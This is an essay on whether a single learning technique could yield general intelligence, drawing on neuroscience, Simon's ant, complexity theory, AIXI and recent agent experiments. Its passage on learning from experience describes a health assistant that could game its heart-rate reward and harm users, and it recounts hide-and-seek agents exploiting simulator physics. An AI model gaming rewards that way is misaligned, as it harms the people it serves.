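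Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean reject the idea that the cortex relies on a single operation. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they propose that it uses a varied set of elementary operations, such as holding something in memory, routing a signal, or choosing the strongest of several candidates. They compare these to the basic instructions of a computer chip, which different areas could combine in different ways. This would explain how similar-looking tissue can do very different jobs. But they were proposing a research programme and had no finished list of operations. They also cited the lack of much progress by uniform neural networks on language and reasoning, which was fair in 2014 but is no longer true.

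Large recordings of brain activity haven't settled whether the brain relies on many mechanisms. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published data from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 regions of the mouse brain. The mice turned a small wheel to show on which side of a screen a faint pattern had appeared. Signals about the pattern appeared in relatively few regions, but signals about movement and reward appeared almost everywhere. This counts against the simple idea that each region has a single job of its own, but it doesn't show whether the regions process those signals in the same way.

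### Outside the cortex

Even if Mountcastle was completely right about the cortex, the rest of the brain would still be a problem for the single-technique view, because several other structures are built quite differently.

The brain needs the hippocampus to form lasting memories of events. Surgeons removed much of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. From then on he forgot new people and conversations within minutes, although he could still reason and talk, and scored above average on intelligence tests. He also got better from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. So learning a skill and remembering an event depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

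The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that three parts of the brain specialise in three kinds of learning. The cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, learns from error signals that indicate how a movement went wrong. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, learn from reward. The cortex mostly picks up regularities in its input without needing error signals or reward. The real division is probably less tidy, but if this scheme is even roughly correct, the brain learns by several rules and wouldn't count as a single technique.

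But these cases don't fit Yudkowsky's comparison with the heart well. Molaison lost most of his ability to form new lasting memories but kept most of his intelligence. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had trouble with balance and speech, but she was married and had a daughter. Such cases show that the brain has distinct parts, but also that general intelligence can survive without some of them, at least when the other parts can partly compensate.

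The size of the human genome suggests a limit on how much of the brain's structure can be specified in advance. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 6 billion bits. The brain has around a hundred trillion connections. Recording even one bit about each would take about 16,000 times as much information as the whole genome contains, so growth and learning must produce most of the detail. But 6 billion bits is enough to describe a great many different mechanisms, and we can't work out from this calculation how many the brain has.

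### What the brain can show about machines

Brains prove that a physical system can have general intelligence. Even if the brain turns out to use many mechanisms, there may be a simpler way to achieve general intelligence, just as aircraft fly without the feathers and flapping wings that birds use.

Some reasons for a brain to have separate parts wouldn't apply to a computer. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, its neurons are slow, and long connections take up space. A newborn animal has to breathe and feed before it has had time to learn anything. Some of the brain's parts may exist only to meet such demands, and a list that includes those parts will overstate what intelligence needs. An engineer can use far more energy, or let a system practise for the equivalent of centuries before it does anything useful.

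If Mountcastle was right that the cortex is uniform, that would help Wang's case more than a varied brain hurts it, because it would show that one mechanism can learn to see, speak and plan. But the cortex would still rely on a larger system for memories, rewards and a body, so its success wouldn't show that the mechanism could do this alone.

Sceptics can best use the brain to identify specific problems that a single technique would have to solve. Molaison's case suggests that slowly learning a skill and remembering a single event make different demands on a system. Someone building AGI from one technique need not copy the hippocampus, but should be able to explain how the machine will remember a conversation it had yesterday.

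## Can a complex environment let one mechanism behave intelligently?

Wang's argument about complicated environments doesn't depend on how the brain is built. Herbert Simon developed the idea in more detail and applied it to people. His ant is the best-known example of it.

### Simon's ant

*The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of Simon's 1969 book, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep ridge of sand at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path looks irregular and hard to describe. But the ant has only a rough sense of where home is, and it deals with each obstacle when it reaches it. The irregularity comes from the beach, and another small creature with the same home might take much the same path.

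Simon thought a machine could do this too. Grey Walter had already built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge. Simon imagined an ant-sized machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything it can't cross, and asked how different its behaviour would be from the ant's. He answered with a hypothesis to test: "An ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple." He thought the complexity of an ant's cells might matter very little for the route it takes.

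Simon then replaced the word "ant" with "man". In this version, people are also quite simple, and most of the apparent complexity of their behavior reflects their environment. Simon qualified this claim in two ways. He discussed only thinking, although he believed the hypothesis held for the whole person. He also counted a person's memory as part of the environment, because it is a huge store of information that the person has to adapt to.

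The qualification about memory greatly changes the claim. An experienced doctor knows thousands of facts about diseases, and Simon counts all of them as part of the environment. That leaves only a few features that stay the same whatever the person is thinking about, such as how few items anyone can hold in mind at once. Simon still wasn't claiming that any mechanism would be enough. Miłkowski points out in *Models of Environment* that these fixed features mattered to Simon because they limit how well a person can adapt to any environment.

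### One rule on two grids

In a small example, a walker starts in the bottom left corner of a grid, and its home is six squares east and four squares north. Its only rule is to step east if home is further east and no rock is in the way, and otherwise to step north. The table gives each rock's position as steps east and north from the start.

| Rocks | Path | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | E E E E E E N N N N | 1 |
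| (2, 0), (4, 1), (5, 2) | E N E E N E N E E N | 7 |
| The same three and (1, 1) | E, then stuck | 0 |

Both successful walks take ten steps. Someone who saw only the second path might guess that the walker was following an elaborate plan, but the walker followed the same rule both times, and three rocks caused the extra turns.

In the last row, the walker gets stuck after one step because there are rocks to the east and north and its rule gives it nothing else to try. A walker with a map could still have got home in ten steps by going north twice at the start. Simon noticed the same weakness in his ant, which doesn't think far ahead and is easy to trap in long detours. His argument covers the second case, where the environment made the walker's path complicated, but leaves out the third, where the walker needed to know something about the environment before it set off.

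### How much complexity the environment can supply

We can make Simon's idea exact. Mathematicians measure the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a million coin tosses. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x. If a deterministic mechanism M runs in a deterministic environment E, and B is a record of what it does over T steps, then

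K(B) ≤ K(M) + K(E) + O(log T)

The last term grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of T. The inequality holds because we can write a program that contains a description of the mechanism, a description of the environment (including where everything starts) and the number T. The program simulates the two together for T steps and prints what the mechanism does. That output is B, so the shortest program for B can't be longer than this one. Writing down T takes few bits, about 20 for a million steps. If chance plays a part, the description of the environment must also include the outcomes of any random events.

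Suppose the walker's home is now 1,000 squares east and 1,000 squares north, and rocks cover much of the grid. The path has 2,000 steps. If no program shorter than 1,500 bits can print this path, and the rule can be programmed in 200 bits, then about 1,300 bits must have come from the rocks.

So complicated behaviour is easy to produce. The inequality gives only an upper limit, though, and a walker that ignores the rocks behaves no more complicatedly because of them. Even a machine that copies random digits from a tape behaves in a very complicated way, but Wang needs a simple mechanism to behave *well* in a complicated environment.

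### What good control requires

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave one condition for behaving well in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He considered a regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it around. Suppose that for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

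A greenhouse heater illustrates Ashby's law of requisite variety. Suppose the temperature outside can be any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and the heater can add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. With 4 responses to 12 disturbances, the heater can at best keep the inside temperature to three values, 10, 11 and 12 degrees. To hold it at exactly 12 degrees, the heater needs 12 settings.

A complicated world demands many different responses, but a mechanism can have many responses without being complicated, so the law doesn't favour the sceptic as it first seems to. The rule "add 12 minus the outside temperature" would fit on one line even if the heater had twelve thousand settings. The law does require the regulator to have enough information about the disturbances to choose between its responses. The regulator also needs a rule that matches responses to disturbances correctly, and anyone who writes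 such a rule has to know something about how greenhouses heat up.

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant tried to prove that this kind of knowledge is unavoidable. Their "good regulator" theorem is famous for the conclusion that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each situation in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every situation would meet this condition, but it could hardly be called a model of anything.

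### Agents with many goals need a model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must contain a model of its environment, or "world model". Researchers use that term for everything from simulators to programs that generate video, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that the environment will move to a particular state when the agent takes a particular action.

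They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from, and faces probabilities that don't change over time.
- The agent has no randomness of its own.
- Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
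- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent.

If P is the true probability of some change in the environment, someone who can only watch how the agent acts when given various goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 10, about 0.07 when n is 100, and about 0.02 when n is 1,000. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one still reveals the probability to within about 0.07 when n is 1,000.

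The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut again. The robot can press a red button, and succeed if the door opens at most 50 times in its next 100 pushes, or press a blue button, and succeed if the door opens more than 50 times. A competent robot presses blue. If we raise the threshold from 50 to 90, it presses red. By trying different thresholds, we find that it switches at about 70, so we can infer from its choices how often the door opens. A robot without this information in some form couldn't have chosen well.

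Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that only has to reach its goal on the next step can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. Simon's ant is close to this case, because it handles each obstacle as it comes, with little thought for the next. So the ant can do without a model of the beach, but an agent that has to carry out many kinds of long plans needs a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues take this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations.

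They also tested the idea on agents that break the assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as the theorem would predict when the agents could handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but they come from a tiny environment.

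In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that act partly at random. The partly random agents must do more than half as well as a perfect agent, and the estimates are less precise. He also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required.

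Neither result shows how many mechanisms an agent needs. The theorem shows only that the agent's way of choosing actions contains the information in the model. The model doesn't have to be a separate part, and the agent might not use it for planning. A sceptic who says that general intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge about the world is right, but this doesn't settle whether it also needs several methods of getting that knowledge.

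### A simple rule can build a complicated system

The theorem seems to contradict Simon. The procedure for extracting the model is a fixed program that works on every agent the theorem covers. A short description of such an agent, together with that program, would therefore be a short description of its world model. So if the world has no short description, even an approximate one, the agent can't have one either. In a complicated world, an agent that is good at many long tasks has to be complicated. (Some worlds are simple, of course. The rules of Go fit on a page, though playing well is hard.)

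But Simon had counted memory as part of the environment. Richens and colleagues count everything that affects the agent's choices as part of the agent, including what it has learned about the world. Their disagreement with Simon is mostly about where the agent ends and the environment begins. A simple learning rule can produce a complicated system by taking in and storing information from a complicated environment.

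The inequality for behaviour also applies to learning. The trained system's complexity is at most the sum of the complexities of the learning rule, the starting state and the environment, plus a small term for the number of steps. A learning rule that fits on a page could produce a trained system that fills a library. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* (2023) applies this to language models, treating the training program as the ant and the text it works through as the beach.

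This is the best way to read Wang's remark, since a technique can still be single however much knowledge the system acquires. But the learning rule must be able to absorb that information. With a single trainable layer, the perceptron's rule could not learn the exclusive-or function, however rich its environment. Any predictor meant to work in every environment also has theoretical limits.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues that evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent" algorithm, went from the simplest replicators to the human mind under the right conditions, and that AI researchers should try something similar. The usual approach is to discover the parts of intelligence one by one, of which he lists dozens of candidates, from attention to planning, and then combine them. He would instead have an algorithm learn the system's structure and how the system should learn, and generate the environments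 in which it practises. He considers generating the environments the hardest and least studied of these tasks. He thinks this route is somewhat more likely than the usual one to reach general AI first, though he is very unsure.

If evolution counts as a single technique, a single technique has already produced general intelligence, even if the brain it produced uses many mechanisms. This is a good argument against the claim that it is impossible in principle for a single technique to achieve general intelligence. It is much less helpful to someone building a machine, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and Clune himself calls the amount of computation unfathomable.

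### Hide-and-seek

A much smaller experiment at OpenAI tested whether the same learning rule achieves more in a richer environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), two teams of one to three simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. The hiders earned +1 at each step if the seekers couldn't see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents earned no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

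All the agents learned by the same standard method, which makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. Over hundreds of millions of games, they went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
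4. About 10 million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it across to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along while holding the box beneath them.
6. The hiders locked every box they weren't using.

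The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Each team was part of the other's environment, so whenever one team learned something, the other had a new problem to solve.

Baker and colleagues then trained agents again in simpler versions of the environment. With the interior walls and all the randomness, six stages appeared. Removing the walls reduced this to four, and also cutting each team to one player reduced it to two. With the walls in place, reducing the teams and fixing the number and shape of the boxes made no difference. The learning method was the same each time, so this is direct evidence that the environment determined how much the agents learned, and that some kinds of complexity mattered more than others.

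The researchers tested how general these skills were by giving the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents trained to seek out novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, including one where they had to remember where they had started. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting objects that had gone out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the agents trained from scratch, even though they had already played hundreds of millions of games involving shelters. They had learned to build shelters as part of a particular game and couldn't easily reuse the skill.

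The experiment supports Wang's view on complicated behaviour, but provides very little support for his view on general intelligence. During training, the network that predicted the agents' future rewards could also see the whole arena, including objects the agents couldn't see. Without this help, the agents never got past the ramp stage with the same computing power. Baker and colleagues thought there were probably no more stages to reach in this arena.

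### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, think this approach can go much further. In *Reward is enough* (Silver, 2021), they and two co-authors propose that trying to maximise reward could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Different environments and rewards would bring out different abilities, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. This is close to Wang's hope, though it relies on a different technique.

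In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argue that progress based only on learning from human data is slowing, and that AI systems should increasingly gather their own data by acting in the world, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). A system that imitates people can match much of what they do, but it has no obvious way to discover what nobody knows. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation, and that get their rewards from measurable results. For example, a health assistant could learn from changes in a user's sleep and heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

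One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This shows that experience can take a system far beyond its human examples, at least where a computer can check the answer at once.

An AI can't practise medicine or politics as quickly and easily as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. The hide-and-seek agents played 380 million games before box-riding appeared. Without a simulator, playing that many games one after another at a minute each would take more than 700 years. Rewards are also harder to define outside games. A health assistant rewarded for lowering someone's heart rate could lower it in ways that harm them.

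Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on the strongest version of the idea. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, it is scaling up learning from reward with no human data. As an investor, Sequoia describes the company's prospects favorably, but if the plan worked on a broad range of problems, it would be very good evidence that a single technique could achieve AGI.

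### A beach with a history

Learning from the environment may depend on human minds more than it seems to. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied how navy crews navigate, extended Simon's parable in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, in a passage that appears online as *Distributed Cognition and how Ants Navigate* (2020). He imagines watching a community of ants for months after a storm has wiped the beach clean. The ants leave chemical trails and shift grains of sand as they walk. Other ants follow the trails, and worn paths to the best food gradually form. An ant that sets out months later goes straight from one good spot to the next. It looks much cleverer than the ants that came just after the storm, but it is the same sort of ant on a beach that earlier ants have improved.

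Human environments are an extreme case of this. A sailor with a chart benefits from centuries of surveying, and people do most of their thinking with words, numbers and tools that other people invented. Simon also says in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (3rd ed., 1996) that we live in a largely man-made world, and that for many of us the important part of it consists of symbols. So Hutchins is drawing a consequence from Simon's view more than refuting it, though Simon's example of a solitary ant makes that consequence easy to miss.

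This raises a problem for Wang's argument. If a simple mechanism behaves intelligently only because intelligent people arranged its environment, some of the intelligence was theirs. People had to choose the states, operators and differences for GPS before it could start. A system that learns from human writing also relies on people's intelligence, though less obviously.

Such a system could still be intelligent. Children also learn from a world full of books and teachers, and we don't credit their teachers with everything they do later. One test is whether the system keeps its ability when the environment changes. Hutchins's ant would be as lost as its ancestors after another storm, because the knowledge was in the roads. By contrast, someone who learned arithmetic at school can use it in a country they have never visited. The hide-and-seek agents fall in between, as they carried some of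 their memory for places into new tasks but little of their building skill.

### Models that build their own environments

More recent work has tried to remove the limit that the hide-and-seek arena imposed, by letting the learner make its own environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several versions. In one, Absolute Zero, a single model sets itself problems and learns by solving them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, go further and have a language model write whole environments, as follows:

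1. The model reads a document written by people and looks at a record of environments that it found difficult before. It then writes a new environment as a short program that sets up a situation, responds to each move and gives a score.
2. It adds a hint that gives away the right approach but not the answer.
3. The same model, with different instructions, tries the environment repeatedly, both with the hint and without it.
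4. Success earns the model a reward as solver. As designer, it earns more for environments where the hint helps a lot and where the solver wins about half the time. Both rewards adjust the same network.

The hint is there to identify problems slightly too hard for the solver to solve alone. An environment is too easy if the solver succeeds without the hint, and too hard or perhaps impossible if it fails even with the hint.

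Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games made in this way, then tested them on eight sets of mathematics, science, programming and logic problems that they had not used in training. The table gives average scores for the largest model, which has about 30 billion adjustable weights.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.2 |
| Fixed collection of environments built by people | 53.0 |
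| Fixed collection written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the record of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the record or any training as designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

The full method did best, so the learner improved more in an environment that changed with it than in a fixed one. Its score on one set of mathematical puzzles rose from 45.0 to 63.3, but on two competition mathematics papers it rose by only about one point. For the partial versions and the GPT-5.5 collection, Liu and colleagues report the best score on these same tests at any point in training, which probably inflates those results a little.

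The results without the human documents support Hutchins. When the model had the documents, 100 of its environments contained about as much variety as 68 completely different ones. That figure fell to 4 without them, and at one stage the model wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Although the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, it still needed a continuing supply of human ideas to keep its environments varied. Silver and Sutton could reply that a program inventing its own games is cut off from the real world, which would be a much richer source of surprises.

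Variety wasn't enough by itself either. The version with neither the record nor designer training still had the documents, and its environments were as varied as the full method's, but it finished almost ten points below the untrained model. The environments also have to suit what the learner can currently do, and in SPADE the designer learns to judge this.

Google DeepMind has tried something similar in three dimensions. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces explorable worlds. The agent then did better than before on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. This is better transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed, but natural landscapes are still fairly similar to city scenes.

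In SPADE, people also chose the learning rule, and the model can't change it. Liu and colleagues add that the designer can't write an environment more complicated than its underlying model can express, so richer environments will require starting with a more capable model.

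## Do any theorems rule a single technique in or out?

Experiments like SPADE can show how far one learning method gets in the environments people have tried. A theorem could cover every case, as Minsky and Papert's proof did for the single-layer perceptron. The mathematical result most favourable to a single technique concerns AIXI, the ideal agent that Wang lists among his unified systems. Three other results seem to count against a single technique.

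### AIXI

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. Decision theory describes how to choose when the odds are known, and Solomonoff's theory describes how to predict when they aren't. The result is an agent for any environment that a computer program could simulate. At each step, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward.

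Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent on one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

- k is the current step, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k.
- q is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that would produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ.
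- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits on some fixed reference computer, U. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simple environments count for more.
- Each Σ adds up the possibilities for whatever is in the brackets after it, and each max picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see each result before it chooses again. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest total.

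Suppose only two programs fit everything so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their shares are 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button earns 1 and pressing the right earns nothing. Under the longer one, the right button earns 5 and the left earns nothing. For a single move, the expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.89, for left and 1/9 × 5, or about 0.56, for right, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, the shorter program was wrong and drops out of the sum.

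AIXI learns by discarding programs, and it plans by looking ahead. Both follow from one formula, so AIXI is a single technique by the standard applied to NARS. Hutter expects reasoning, creativity and most other traits of intelligence to emerge from the formula, but he admits that he has proved only some of this. For example, logic is not in the formula, and nobody has shown that AIXI would learn to reason logically in order to get more reward.

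AIXI is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is too complicated to come from one principle, if intelligence means earning rewards in many environments. But the formula specifies what an agent should do without giving a practical way to do it. Much like Wang, Hutter attributes AI's early failures to the wrong approach or too little computing power.

### The cost of running it

No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", which means a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

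His 2000 paper also describes a version that can run. It does at least as well as any other agent limited to time t and space l, but needs computing time of the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is only 300 bits, enough for about 38 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Programmers have built much cruder approximations of AIXI. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games in this way. In 2015 a DeepMind team reported a method that learned 49 such games, reaching roughly human level on more than half, though it trained a separate network for each game. So the ambition was reasonable, but the team pursued it with neural networks rather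 than an approximation of AIXI.

### A bad reference machine

U would still have a problem even with unlimited computing power. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of reference machine determines which environments count as simple. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the number of mistakes by a bounded amount.

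Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that acting is different from predicting. For any behaviour that a program can specify, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that seems normal while the agent keeps to that behaviour but never gives reward again once it does anything else. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short program, so AIXI assigns it a high probability from the start.

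The construction gives the threatening environment 1/ε times the weight of AIXI's ordinary beliefs. If ε is 0.1, AIXI gives the threat a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%. With rewards that run from 0 to 1, disobeying is then worth at most 0.09. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. It also never learns that the threat is empty, because the normal and threatening environments look identical to an agent that obeys.

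The same trick can make AIXI do worse than chance. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck on a behaviour that is right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They conclude that AIXI is not known to be optimal in any sense that is both meaningful and independent of the choice of machine.

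Making the agent explore more is a partial remedy. One variant eventually does as well as possible on average, whichever machine it uses, but it has to try actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous. It can even meet this standard by getting trapped where no good outcomes remain, because doing as well as possible is then easy. AIXI therefore needs sensible starting assumptions, which its formula doesn't supply.

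### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems make this need for assumptions explicit. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert published in 1996, a learner sees some labelled examples and then labels new ones "yes" or "no". If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, every learner gets 50% of the new examples right on average.

A forecaster sees whether Monday and Tuesday are wet or dry, then has to predict Wednesday. The three days have eight possible sequences of weather. Whatever the forecaster sees, two of the eight fit, one with a wet Wednesday and one with a dry Wednesday, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. Always predicting the same weather as Tuesday is therefore right in four of the eight sequences, and so is always predicting the opposite.

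The proof for larger problems works the same way, because past examples give no information about new ones when all labellings are equally likely. But real weather tends to persist. If Wednesday's weather matches Tuesday's three times out of four, the first forecaster is right 75% of the time and the second 25%.

The theorem gives no advantage to a combination of methods, although people often cite it as a reason to use a different method for each kind of problem. A system that chooses among a hundred specialised methods is also a learner, so its average is 50% too.

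Another version of the theorem doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. This rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but according to Wang no AGI researcher is trying to build one. A machine for the problems people face doesn't have to solve every possible problem.

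Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are nothing like a random sample of all possible problems. A list of random labels almost never has a description much shorter than the list itself. The chance that one is at least 100 bits shorter is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10³⁰. But when they compressed the labels of real datasets with trained neural networks, they usually saved a lot of space, even after counting the space needed to store the network.

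Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, and the researchers could prove limits on the networks' error that accounted for most of their measured performance. A preference for simple patterns seems useful well beyond the problems a network was designed for.

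This is a convincing reply to the theorem, but it doesn't show that one learner can handle everything, because data can have a short description that is practically impossible to find. An encryption program, for example, may be short, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. Shared simplicity makes a general learner possible in principle, but researchers still have to find out which real problems it can learn.

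### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a predictor that computers can run might be both simple and nearly universal. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and measured its complexity by the length of the shortest program that implements it.

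His theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any predictor and generate a sequence by always writing the opposite of its next guess.
2. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns this sequence.
3. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor.
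4. A simple predictor thus always fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, it can't be much simpler than n.

For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy to continue.

This seems to count against the hope that a simple core can learn to be generally intelligent. Learning from the sequence itself doesn't avoid the theorem, since Legg already allows the predictor to learn from any amount of it. If a system is first trained on other data, though, the predictor is the trained system, and most of its complexity can come from that data, as with the page-long learning rule that produces a library-sized system. The theorem therefore doesn't require the learning rule to be complex. But the training data would have to contain the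 right information, and a huge collection of human writing might not.

Complexity in Legg's sense also isn't the same as a variety of methods. To show that powerful predictors exist, he describes one that has a single long number built in: the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of that size side by side until this many have produced enough output, then copies one that matches the sequence so far. This is one method, and almost all of its complexity is in the digits of the number. (Finding that number is another matter, because no general procedure can compute it.)

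The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very hard to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Ordinary problems seem unlikely to depend on sequences harder than this. The short predictor is impractical, though, because it tries every program up to a certain length, which takes far more than 2ⁿ steps.

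Legg's final theorem shows that beyond some level of complexity, which he puts at roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly claims that no computable procedure can correctly certify which systems have AGI. These are obstacles to verifying a general intelligence, but they don't prevent anyone from building one.

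### Is learning from people intractable?

The most direct attempt at an impossibility proof is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Roughly, a problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases.

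Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes their formal version of the problem. The learner receives examples that each pair a situation with what a person did in it. It must find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds acceptably to new situations slightly more often than chance. If one of four possible responses is acceptable, the program has to do only slightly better than 25%. This is a very low standard, so a proof that learners can't meet it would be a powerful result.

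The proof depends on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists believe is intractable. We have a source of labelled examples and know that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. A fast learner of human behaviour could supposedly solve this problem. We would give it the examples and check whether the program it found beat chance. Since no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance should exist, no such learner should exist either.

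Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the proof first assumes the examples come from human behaviour, but its reduction lets them come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on, say, the output of a cryptographic function. The proof shows only that no efficient learner can handle every such source, which computer scientists already knew.

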